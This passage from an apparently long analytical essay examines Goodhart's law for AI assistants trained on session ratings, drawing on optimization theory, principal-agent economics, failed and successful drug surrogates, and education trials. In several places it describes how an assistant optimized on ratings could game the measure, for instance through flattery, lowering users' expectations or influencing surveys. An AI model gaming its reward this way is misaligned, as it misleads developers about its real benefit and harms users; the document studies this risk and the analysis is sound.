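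Heavy tails do not always cause trouble either. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores come mostly from options that are exceptional, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the measure becomes more reliable as selection becomes stricter. In one of their examples with a thinner-tailed goal, the decline starts only when selection is limited to about the top one in four million options. Their numerical results suggest that with log-normal errors the goal can rise, fall and rise again, though they have no proof of this.

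It is hard to know which case applies to session ratings. A rating on a five-star scale cannot be wrong by more than four stars, so its errors have no heavy tail. But developers often train on the score from a reward model, which usually has no upper limit. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the limit is about the top half of the options. At 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and training selects far more strictly than that.

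They also simulate a recommender system whose users gradually acquire a taste for whatever it shows them. The designers' measure of user satisfaction is correct except that it underestimates how quickly tastes shift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the measure correlated 0.8 with true satisfaction. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a true score of 986. The best true score available was 56,539. They acknowledge that the simulation is too simple to be evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that an error about how the system changes its users is enough to produce the effect.

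Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on how far they optimize, because nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimization becomes harmful. They consider harm the plausible default because the harmless cases require narrow conditions. But the tail results show that the outcome depends on how extreme the errors are and how they relate to the goal. Both would have to be checked for each measure, so the results don't establish that harm is the default.

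### Measures that leave something out

In the models so far, the error is random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), instead models a measure that fails because it omits part of what matters. The paper describes the world by a list of features, such as how pleasant a user's sessions are and how much time the user spends with friends. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Every feature has a lowest possible level, and raising any feature uses more of some limited resource, such as the user's free hours.

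Their basic theorem is that if optimization of the proxy settles on some state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level there. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, which would free some of the resource without affecting the proxy, and then use it to increase a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

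In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) illustrates the theorem with two features, x and y. True value is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a value of about 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, optimizing it from a starting state of (3, 3) leads to about (4.25, 0) and lowers the true value from 6 to about 4.25.

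The theorem doesn't specify a path between start and finish. If the optimizer first uses up the spare resource and only then trades away y, the figures are these:

| Stage | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No spare resource left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some of y traded for x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Most of y traded for x | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

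At first the proxy and the true value rise together. Once the resource runs out, each further gain in x requires a larger sacrifice of y than the last. If x is the pleasantness of sessions and y is time with friends, an assistant can improve its user's life until extra hours with it start to replace hours with friends.

Starting from (2, 2), where the value is 4, the same optimization ends in a gain of 0.25. Neth uses this case against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's further claim that optimizing a proxy eventually does harm. Their claim rests on a condition called *compactness*, which requires, roughly, that nobody can keep moving in any direction forever without either exceeding the budget or falling below any given level of value. They prove that under this condition true value can fall below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough. But in the real world it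 may not be able to. In the example, optimizing from (2, 2) does no harm because y cannot fall below zero.

The compactness condition is also too strict, because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. Neth rescales the value x + y to lie between 0 and 1, which leaves the ranking of states unchanged. Optimizing x still ends in the same inferior corner, but the condition no longer holds.

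Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state where true value is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy then cannot reach the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were. In the example, Actual Balance fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25.

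Actual Balance nearly assumes the theorem's conclusion, since it stipulates that the kind of state the optimizer ends up in is worse than the present one. It is still useful, because a company can ask whether it is true. Most people would surely be worse off with the most enjoyable sessions possible and no friends than they are now. It is much less clear that an assistant could cause this, because the theorem assumes an optimizer that controls every feature and continues to the very end, whereas an assistant has limited influence over anyone's friendships. Neth grants that a lack of control might prevent the failure and that the results concern only the long run.

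In the example, the best possible value is 6.64 and the value at the proxy's maximum is 4.25, so optimizing the proxy loses 2.39. Finding out and pursuing the true value is worthwhile if it takes resources worth less than that, measured in the same units. A company could use the same test to decide whether to study its users' loneliness.

### Reinforcement learning and early stopping

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward often rises and then falls during training. They study small artificial worlds in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. They describe the agent's behavior by how often it takes each action in each state, so each possible behavior is a point in space. Together the points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves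 the agent's behavior as far as possible in that direction.

If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, training on the proxy improves both at first. Then the path hits a face of the solid and has to turn along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Suppose the proxy counts only movement east, while the true reward is 0.6 times movement east plus 0.8 times movement north. A step due east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.6 to the true reward. If a face then forces the path southeast, each step might go 0.6 east and 0.8 south. Training continues because the proxy still gains 0.6 per step, but the true reward changes by 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

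To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated random pairs of true and proxy rewards in several kinds of simulated environment, including grids, trees and a cliff edge. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward. We can't infer from this how often it happens with real products, because people design measures such as session ratings deliberately rather than generating them at random.

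Their remedy is to stop training early. The developer must supply an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop once a step raises the proxy by less than sin θ times the gain from a step of the same length in the proxy's own direction. In the example, the angle is about 53°, whose sine is 0.8. The proxy gains 0.6 per step along the wall, so training stops at the wall.

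This rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every one of their runs. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world, because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ. Had the true reward in the example favored the south instead of the north, each step along the wall would have added a full point, and the rule would have given that up. If the developer underestimates θ, the agent may do as badly as it would have without the rule. One way to estimate θ is to evaluate the true reward directly on some cases, but for a session rating this means collecting the distal data that the rating was supposed to replace.

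### Distortion and noise

Economists encountered the same problem in performance pay. An employer wants valuable work but can pay only for what it can measure. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models employees who divide their attention among several tasks, so that higher pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. A later paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002), describes a performance measure by two properties. *Distortion* is how far the measure is misaligned with what the employer values, and *noise* is the random variation that exposes the employee to risk.

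Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, restate the model in a convenient form. Let f be the list of amounts that a unit of effort on each task adds to true value, and g the list of amounts it adds to the measure. The employee receives a fixed wage plus α for each point on the measure. The best value of α is

α = |f| |g| cos θ / (|g|² + rσ²)

Here |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists treated as vectors, θ is the angle between them, r is the employee's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The value of cos θ is 1 when the measure weighs the tasks in the same proportions as true value does. It is 0 when the two are unrelated, and the employer should then not tie pay to the measure. More noise also lowers the best rate, because a risk-averse employee wants compensation for pay that depends on luck.

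With |f| = |g| = 1, the best contract achieves a share cos²θ / (1 + rσ²) of the gain that a perfect measure would allow. Suppose a company employs human advisers and can pay them by their clients' life satisfaction, a distal measure, or by session ratings, a proximal one:

| Measure | cos θ | rσ² | Best pay rate | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 10% |
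| Ratings, moderate distortion | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 33% |
| Ratings, severe distortion | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 8% |

Life satisfaction is aligned with true value but so noisy that the company can barely use it, while ratings are precise but only partly aligned. The moderately distorted rating is easily the best of the three measures, so it can be reasonable to choose a proximal measure knowing its faults. In this model, a distorted measure wastes effort but never lowers true value as long as cos θ is positive. Unlike Holmström and Milgrom's model, this one has no fixed budget of attention. It also has no limit at which the direction of improvement changes.

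Schnedler (2006) proved in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* that a perfectly aligned measure is sure to beat an equally responsive but misaligned one only if all tasks are equally difficult and don't affect one another. Otherwise, as Schnedler (2008) put it in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, the best measure is "tilted toward tasks that the agent finds easy". Schnedler's formula for independent tasks gives no weight to a task that adds nothing to true value, so it doesn't justify rewarding an assistant for flattery, which is easy but worthless.

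Paying more for the neglected task may not help either. According to *Misaligned Agents* (2026), stronger incentives on a poorly measured task lead to more gaming, and an employer may do better to hire a manager whose personal bias counteracts the neglect. The equivalent for an AI developer might be to start from a model that is blunter than users like.

Removing the explicit reward for a measure may not remove the incentive to optimize it. A school that uses standardized tests without paying teachers for the results avoids one incentive to teach to the test, but Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that good scores can still earn a teacher a better reputation and later a higher salary. Similarly, a company that keeps ratings out of training but consults them at every launch review still gives its staff an incentive to raise them.

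Baker's model applies to AI with one change. An AI in training has no aversion to risk, so r is zero and the noise term disappears from the formula. Noise still matters because the developer needs more data to average it out, but more data does not remove distortion. The case for a proximal measure is therefore strongest for a small company with few users, and weakens as the number of users grows.

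### What changes when the measure is proximal

These results apply to any imperfect measure, no matter how late it is taken. If a developer could train on a life satisfaction survey five years after the conversations, the assistant might learn to raise scores by lowering its users' expectations of life or influencing how they fill in surveys. The regressional effect may well be worse for a distal measure. If the variance from luck in the survey is nine times the variance from the assistant's quality, only a tenth of an apparent gain is real, compared with half in the earlier example. With a hundred times as many respondents, the share would rise to about 92%, but only if the error is pure sampling noise.

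Proximal measures that are early or narrow in content leave more out, so they are more likely to omit something valuable that competes with what they measure for hours or attention. Later measures, such as customer retention, also leave things out, but to a lesser degree.

The responsiveness that makes a proximal measure attractive for evaluation also makes it easier to over-optimize, because each comparison needs fewer users. Under the earlier assumptions about sample size, a comparison needs 126 users with ratings and about 12,600 with life satisfaction. A company with 1.26 million users can therefore run 10,000 comparisons on ratings but only 100 on life satisfaction. If ratings have heavy-tailed errors or omit something important, the additional comparisons take the company further into the range where ratings mislead.

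A short horizon is not in itself the problem. In the artificial worlds of Karwowski and colleagues, true reward fell slightly less for agents that gave later rewards less weight, although the correlation was very weak (0.07). But the proxy and the true reward had the same horizon, so the experiment didn't test a short-term proxy for a long-term goal.

It is also harder to know when to stop optimizing a proxy if results on the real goal are slow to appear. Neth considers a modest policy of optimizing a proxy until things get worse and then replacing it, but notes that the harm may appear only after a delay. If an assistant's effect on loneliness takes six months to show and the company retrains it on ratings every month, the company will have retrained it about six more times before seeing the first bad result.

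## Drug trials in which surrogates failed or held

Doctors have acted on quick surrogate measures for decades, and in some cases a large randomized trial later recorded what happened to the patients. Some surrogates led to well-known disasters, others have worked for a long time, and nobody has checked many of the rest.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s cardiologists had good reason to think that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives. Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Fleming and DeMets put the risk of cardiac death in people with such rhythms at almost four times the usual level. Frequent premature beats predicted death even among patients whose hearts pumped equally well. A badly timed beat can set off a fatal rhythm, so a drug that removed the beats should have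 prevented some deaths.

Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed premature ventricular beats very effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved both for patients whose abnormal heart rhythms were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms, although no trial had shown that the drugs prolonged life. Doctors then prescribed them much more widely. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

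By then the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute was running a trial called CAST. The agency's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a design that favored the surrogate. The trial enrolled heart attack survivors who had a weakened heart and at least six premature beats an hour, but mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. Only those whose premature beats fell by at least 80% entered the double-blind comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone whose survival the trial compared.

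According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), this part of the study ended because 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The final count was 63 of 755 compared with 26 of 743, or one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped early after 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

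The figure of one death in 21 may not hold for all 200,000 users, because many of them had other rhythm disorders, for which the trial provides no estimate.

A later analysis of the trial helps explain why doctors had not recognized the danger from clinical experience. Patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. The easy responders were already at lower risk, so a doctor comparing the two groups would have wrongly concluded that suppression worked. The drugs then raised their risk, and the investigators could not fully explain how. Such drugs can themselves cause dangerous rhythms, but patients taking them also died more often of shock after a new heart attack.

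### Torcetrapib and venetoclax

People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have less heart disease. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) describes how researchers found people in Japan whose HDL was extremely high because they lacked a protein called CETP. A drug that blocked CETP should therefore raise HDL, and torcetrapib did. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007), 15,067 patients were given a statin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half were randomly assigned to take torcetrapib as well. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the harmful cholesterol, had fallen by 25%.

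The trial was meant to last four and a half years, but its safety board ended it after a median follow-up of 18 months. The death rate was 58% higher with torcetrapib, and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports 49 cardiovascular deaths with torcetrapib versus 35 without it, and 40 versus 20 deaths from other causes.

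Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, which makes the body retain salt. Rader thought these side effects probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths. This would be an opposing direct effect of the kind VanderWeele described. But the explanation is incomplete, since patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often (0.9% against 1.5%). It also doesn't obviously account for the nine deaths from infection in the torcetrapib group, when there were none in the other group. As in CAST, the patients who responded best to the drug also did best. Those whose HDL rose most had the fewest cardiovascular events, even though the drug made such events more common overall.

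Rader warned against giving up on the idea because of one flawed molecule. Later trials tested three other drugs that block CETP. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 30% and evacetrapib more than doubled it, but neither reduced cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib also doubled HDL and cut major coronary events by 9%, but its effect on LDL and related particles could account for a benefit of that size. HDL therefore looks like a surrogate that accompanies good health but does little to cause it.

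Cancer trials often use *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. In the BELLINI trial, researchers assigned 291 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, to standard treatment plus either venetoclax or a placebo. The ASCO Post's *Venetoclax Added to Bortezomib Plus Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma* gives the first results. Median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months with placebo, and signs of the cancer disappeared in 19% of patients on venetoclax and 3% on placebo. But patients on venetoclax died at about twice the rate, with 41 deaths among 194 patients compared with 11 among 97 on placebo. Infections were about equally common in both groups, but eight patients on venetoclax died of them and none on placebo did.

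Progression-free survival counts deaths, but it didn't reveal the deaths the drug caused here because far more patients avoided progression than died early. A composite measure can improve even when the distal outcome it includes gets worse.

The evidence of harm has since weakened. *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports a median follow-up of almost four years, by which time 40% of the venetoclax group and 37% of the placebo group had died. The estimated death rate was 19% higher with venetoclax, with a confidence interval from 20% lower to 77% higher. The difference in progression-free survival was as large as before. BELLINI is therefore good evidence that doubling this surrogate need not lengthen life, but only weak evidence that venetoclax shortened it over the whole period. Kumar and colleagues still advise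 against the drug for most patients with relapsed myeloma.

### Other failures, and a drug that the surrogate missed

Fleming and DeMets collected similar cases from several branches of medicine. The figure for the treated group comes first in each comparison below.

| Treatment | Evidence | Quick measure | Patients' outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinidine for an irregular heartbeat | Six trials | Normal rhythm after a year: 50% v 25% | Deaths: 2.9% v 0.8% |
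| Milrinone for heart failure | One survival trial, after smaller studies | Stronger pumping and more exercise | Deaths: 29% v 23% |
| Fluoride for osteoporosis | 202 women over four years | Bone density in the lower spine up 35% | Fractures outside the spine: 72 v 24 |
| Early rather than delayed zidovudine for HIV | 1,749 patients over three years | Higher count of CD4 immune cells | Deaths: 95 v 76 |
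| Leucovorin added to chemotherapy for bowel cancer | Almost 1,400 patients | Tumors shrank in 23% v 11% | Survival almost the same |

The difference in deaths with zidovudine could be due to chance, but nothing in the trial suggested that the higher cell count helped. The explanation for the fluoride result seems clear. The new bone was dense but brittle, so density no longer indicated strength.

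Surrogates can also make an effective treatment look useless. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder, immune cells engulf bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers hoped that gamma-interferon would restore the killing, and they first planned a short placebo-controlled trial that would measure only that. Before it began, they lengthened it so that they could count serious infections. Of the 63 patients on interferon, 14 had a serious infection, compared with 30 of the 65 on placebo, and Fleming and DeMets put the reduction in the rate of repeated infections at 70%. The laboratory measures of killing showed no detectable change, so the original trial would have led doctors to discard the drug.

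Nobody knows how common such misses are, because a drug that fails to move the surrogate seldom reaches a long trial.

### Surrogates that held

In the early 1990s, cholesterol looked like a doubtful surrogate. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 randomized trials of diets, hormones and mostly older drugs. On average, these treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall deaths were 1% higher.

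A Scandinavian trial published in 1994 tested simvastatin, a statin, in 4,444 patients with heart disease. The drug lowered their cholesterol by 25% and deaths from any cause by 30%. Over about five years, 182 patients on simvastatin died, compared with 256 on placebo. The trial could not show whether the drug prevented deaths by lowering cholesterol.

In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, a group that pools patients' records, combined 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. Each reduction of 1 mmol/L in LDL cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth, so treatments that lowered LDL further also prevented more events. This trial-level association, which HDL lacked, has since held for other drugs that help the liver remove LDL from the blood, including some developed after statins had been shown to work. These drugs have shown about the same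 benefit per unit of LDL reduction.

Two further trials reported in November 2026 tested blood fats as surrogates. Inclisiran, an injection that lowers LDL, reduced major cardiovascular events in patients already taking other cholesterol drugs, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026). The other trial tested pelacarsen, which lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level depends largely on genes. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78% in more than 8,300 patients but did not change how soon they had a cardiovascular event.

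The pelacarsen result is troubling because the evidence for the surrogate went beyond correlation. Human genetics had long suggested that lipoprotein(a) causes heart disease (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). One possible explanation is that inherited levels act over a lifetime, while the drug acted for a few years in people who were already ill. Even good evidence that a measure helps cause a disease may not show that changing it late will help.

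The FDA still relies on LDL. In July 2026 it approved enlicitide, a pill with the same target as inclisiran. *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that the approval rested on two trials in which the drug lowered LDL by 56% and 59%. LDL is a much safer basis for predicting enlicitide's benefit than HDL was for predicting torcetrapib's, because other drugs that act on enlicitide's target have already prevented heart attacks.

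Blood pressure has a similar record as a surrogate. In one early trial, a program that began with diuretics, which remove salt and water from the body, reduced deaths by 17% among people with mildly high blood pressure. A later trial, SHEP, assigned 4,736 people aged 60 or over to low-dose diuretics or placebo, and the treated group had about a third fewer strokes.

In 1996 Fleming and DeMets objected that doctors were extending this evidence to newer and far more expensive drugs that might do harm in other ways. ALLHAT, a trial of more than 40,000 patients, partly answered this objection. In the trial, blood pressure was a good guide to some outcomes but not to heart failure. Patients on two of the newer kinds of drug had heart attacks about as often as those on a diuretic. But the researchers dropped another drug, doxazosin, because patients on it developed heart failure about twice as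 often as those on the diuretic, even though their blood pressure was only slightly higher.

The early HIV trials relied on CD4 counts. In 16 large trials that Fleming reviewed, the count improved significantly in seven of the eight where treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not. If half of all treatments work, learning that a treatment improved the CD4 count would raise its chance of working from 50% to only 54%.

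*Viral load*, the amount of HIV in the blood, has been a better surrogate. Fleming and DeMets had worried that a new class of drugs, protease inhibitors, reduced it too briefly to matter. The following year, a US trial called ACTG 320 gave 1,156 patients two older drugs, with or without a protease inhibitor. Viral load fell much further in patients given the protease inhibitor. Of these patients, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others, and 1.4% died, compared with 3.1%. Pooled data from other trials showed that patients whose viral load fell further and stayed down had a lower risk of AIDS, and the FDA came to accept viral load as a basis for full approval.

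Much of that evidence was at the individual level. In 2000 the HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group pooled 16 trials of older drugs and concluded that short-term changes in viral load and CD4 count were imperfect surrogates. Treatments with similar effects on these markers could still differ in their effects on AIDS and death. Viral load is probably a more reliable surrogate with modern drug combinations, which can suppress the virus for years.

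### How often surrogates have strong support

CAST and torcetrapib are famous because their results were surprising, so they don't show how often surrogates fail. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that wants faster drug development, cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis of the trial-level association. Of the other 15, only three showed consistently strong associations.

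On these figures, 8% of the surrogates had consistently strong support. Most of the other 92% had not been tested in this way, so the figures don't show that they are misleading. But a company that chooses an untested surrogate as its measure has little more than a plausible argument for relying on it.

The FDA has had a formal program for testing surrogates since a 2016 law, and it asks for evidence of a strong trial-level association. It accepted bone density for osteoporosis trials in December 2025, more than 12 years after researchers began assembling the evidence, even though decades of trials had already recorded both density and fractures. Only four other surrogates were then under review in the program. The FDA still accepts many older surrogates based on precedent, and the Institute for Progress complains that the agency rarely audits them.

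Even a qualified surrogate can mislead about an unusual drug, since fluoride would still look good on a density scan.

### Provisional approval and confirmatory trials

Since 1992, the FDA's *accelerated approval* program has let companies sell a drug for a serious disease if it improves an unproven surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, usually with a more meaningful outcome. The FDA can convert the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, or withdraw the drug if it fails.

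Conditional approval worked as intended for flosequinan, an early heart failure drug. The FDA approved it because it improved patients' ability to exercise, but required a trial of its effect on survival. The trial found that the drug raised the death rate by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

The FDA approved melflufen, another myeloma drug, in 2021 on the results of a study of 157 patients, 29% of whom responded (Bobin, Gruchet and colleagues, 2021, *Novel Non-Immunologic Agents for Relapsed and Refractory Multiple Myeloma*). That July the FDA suspended enrollment in all melflufen trials because a randomized trial called OCEAN had shown a higher risk of death with the drug, although early results from OCEAN also showed a slightly higher response rate with melflufen than with the comparison drug. The company stopped selling melflufen in the United States within months, but the FDA did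 not formally withdraw its approval until 2024.

The pathway also depends on how carefully the FDA judges what is "reasonably likely". In 2021 it approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Several large trials had already failed to show that clearing amyloid reliably slowed the disease. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned, Medicare restricted coverage, and the company later withdrew the drug. Amyloid may still have some value as a surrogate, since lecanemab, which also clears it, slowed decline slightly in a trial of 1,795 patients and received regular approval in 2023.

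The best overall figures are for cancer drugs. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such evidence. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still awaiting a decision after a median of more than six years.

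The 43% shows that a promise to collect distal data later often leaves it unclear for years whether a drug works. Patients and doctors have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug without one, and a company already selling the drug has little reason to hurry. The figure is not a success rate for the surrogates or an estimate of how many of the drugs work. Some confirmatory trials measured only another surrogate, and control patients in others may have switched to the new drug, which would hide a difference in survival.

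Congress tried to fix these incentives in December 2022. It allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and gave the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing drugs, which the FDA first used for melflufen. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed that "under way" generally mean the trial has begun to enroll patients and has a realistic completion date. In another draft, from August 2025, it recommended that randomized cancer trials check overall survival for signs of harm even when survival is not the main outcome. Trials could then still use a faster measure like progression-free survival, but a result like BELLINI's would be harder to miss.

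### Whether these are cases of Goodhart's law

A surrogate can fail when nobody is aiming at it. Flecainide would have endangered heart attack survivors even if their doctors had prescribed it for some reason other than to improve the surrogate. A failure counts as a case of Goodhart's law only if aiming at the surrogate made the failure more likely.

A company that searches for compounds that raise HDL will keep those that raise it most, including any that also cause side effects. In CAST, doctors also searched within each patient, trying different drugs and doses until premature beats had fallen by 80%. But these searches are short, and companies also test compounds for toxicity before giving them to thousands of people. Training an assistant on session ratings is a far longer search, and it has no equivalent of a toxicity test unless the developer adds one.

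A drug also cannot adapt to the measure used to judge it. The nearest exception is a drug that interferes with the measurement. When researchers planned to judge finasteride by whether biopsies found prostate cancer, Fleming and DeMets worried that it would shrink the prostate and change the results of the blood test that prompts doctors to take a biopsy. The number of cancers found could then change even if the number of men with cancer did not. Still, finasteride would affect the blood test in the same way whether or not anyone used the test as a measure, whereas training strengthens any behavior that raises a model's score.

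Surrogates influence where drug developers invest. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study comparing blood cancers, where 92% of approvals relied on short-term surrogates, with solid tumors, where 53% did. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. A quick measure can therefore draw effort toward diseases that have one, much as an employee neglects tasks that nobody measures. The figures also support using surrogates, because without surrogates some useful drugs would never attract the money for a trial.

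LDL cholesterol is the best evidence that a surrogate can stay predictive after long use as a target. Companies have been selecting drugs for their ability to lower it for some forty years, and it still predicted the benefit of inclisiran. It has predicted benefit best for drugs that help the liver clear LDL from the blood, and less well for drugs that work in other ways, such as torcetrapib.

Drug regulators have another advantage over AI developers because a drug doesn't change after its trial. The torcetrapib in the final trial was the same molecule that the company hoped to sell, and a statin that prevented heart attacks in 1994 will still do so today. If a company trains an assistant further after its confirmatory trial, the results may no longer apply.

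## Social programs measured early and late

Schools and training programs resemble an AI assistant more than drugs do, because they work by changing what people know and how they behave. Evaluators have also measured some programs' effects repeatedly, from test scores on the last day to arrests and earnings decades later. The results show how much an effect depends on the choice of measure, and later results sometimes contradict earlier ones.

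### Tests close to the program and tests further away

Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education*, compared 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programs. Effects were about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. Small studies also reported effects about twice as large as those in large studies, so some of the gap between tests might have come from other differences between the studies. But Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin, in a review of 373 studies and 1,553 effects (according to EdCentral's summary), still found larger effects on tests made by researchers or developers after controlling for study quality and program type.

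Marta Pellegrini of the University of Florence calculated the average effects in reading and mathematics studies that a US government clearinghouse had accepted. They were 0.52 standard deviations on tests made by researchers or developers and 0.19 on independent tests, according to an article by Robert Slavin in HuffPost. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial needs about 58 pupils per arm to detect the larger effect and about 435 to detect the smaller, so a researcher who writes the test can use less than a seventh as many pupils.

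Part of the explanation is that some tests cover material only the treated pupils studied. If a program teaches probability to eight-year-olds while the comparison classes study multiplication, a probability test will show a large effect. Slavin and Madden (2011) compared tests like this with tests of material both groups had studied, and found much larger effects on the first kind in every comparison.

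A program's effect can also be concentrated in a few of a test's questions. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, obtained pupils' answers to individual questions for 54 outcomes from 32 randomized trials. Effects were larger on tests where they varied more from question to question. Adjusting for this variation reduced the gap between effects on researchers' tests and on independent tests only from 0.14 to 0.12 standard deviations. Halpin, in *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses*, attributes 68% of the gap to effects on particular questions that would not carry over to another test of the same skill. Halpin's example is a program that raised scores by 0.30 standard deviations on the researchers' test and 0.05 on an independent one. The two estimates come from different methods, and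 it isn't clear which is more accurate.

Gilbert and Soland point out that an independent test may cover so little of what a program taught that it misses a real improvement, so the smaller effect isn't necessarily the right one.

Autism therapies show a similar pattern. Yoder and colleagues found effects more often on proximal measures than on distal ones, and most often on context-bound measures. The probability of an effect on these was 82%, according to *Effectiveness of Responsivity Intervention Strategies on Prelinguistic and Language Outcomes*.

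*From Self-Regulation to Function* (Chen et al., 2026) pooled 25 randomized trials of programs that teach autistic children to manage their emotions, attention and behavior, and examined how the children functioned in daily life. The average effect was 0.76 standard deviations on aspects of functioning that the program had taught directly and 0.25 on broader ones. These figures mostly come from different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain some of the gap. The gap was smaller, and just short of statistical significance, among trials that gave the control group another activity instead of nothing. The comparison was also exploratory. The effect on broader functioning was still positive, so the proximal measures overstated the benefit but correctly indicated that there was one.

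Trial quality may matter as much as the choice of measure. Project AIM, a large review of therapies for young autistic children by Micheal Sandbank and colleagues, found benefits from three types of therapy when it included studies of every design. *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* (2026) reports that only two of the three still showed benefits in randomized trials. When Sandbank and colleagues also excluded outcomes that the assessors' expectations could have biased, no type of therapy had a significant effect on any outcome. A parent who has delivered a therapy for months and then rates the child provides a measure that is both close to the therapy and easy to bias, and a user who rates a conversation with an AI assistant is in much the same position.

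### Gains that fade and gains that return

All these comparisons concern how close a measure is in content. To see what time does, evaluators have to return to the same people.

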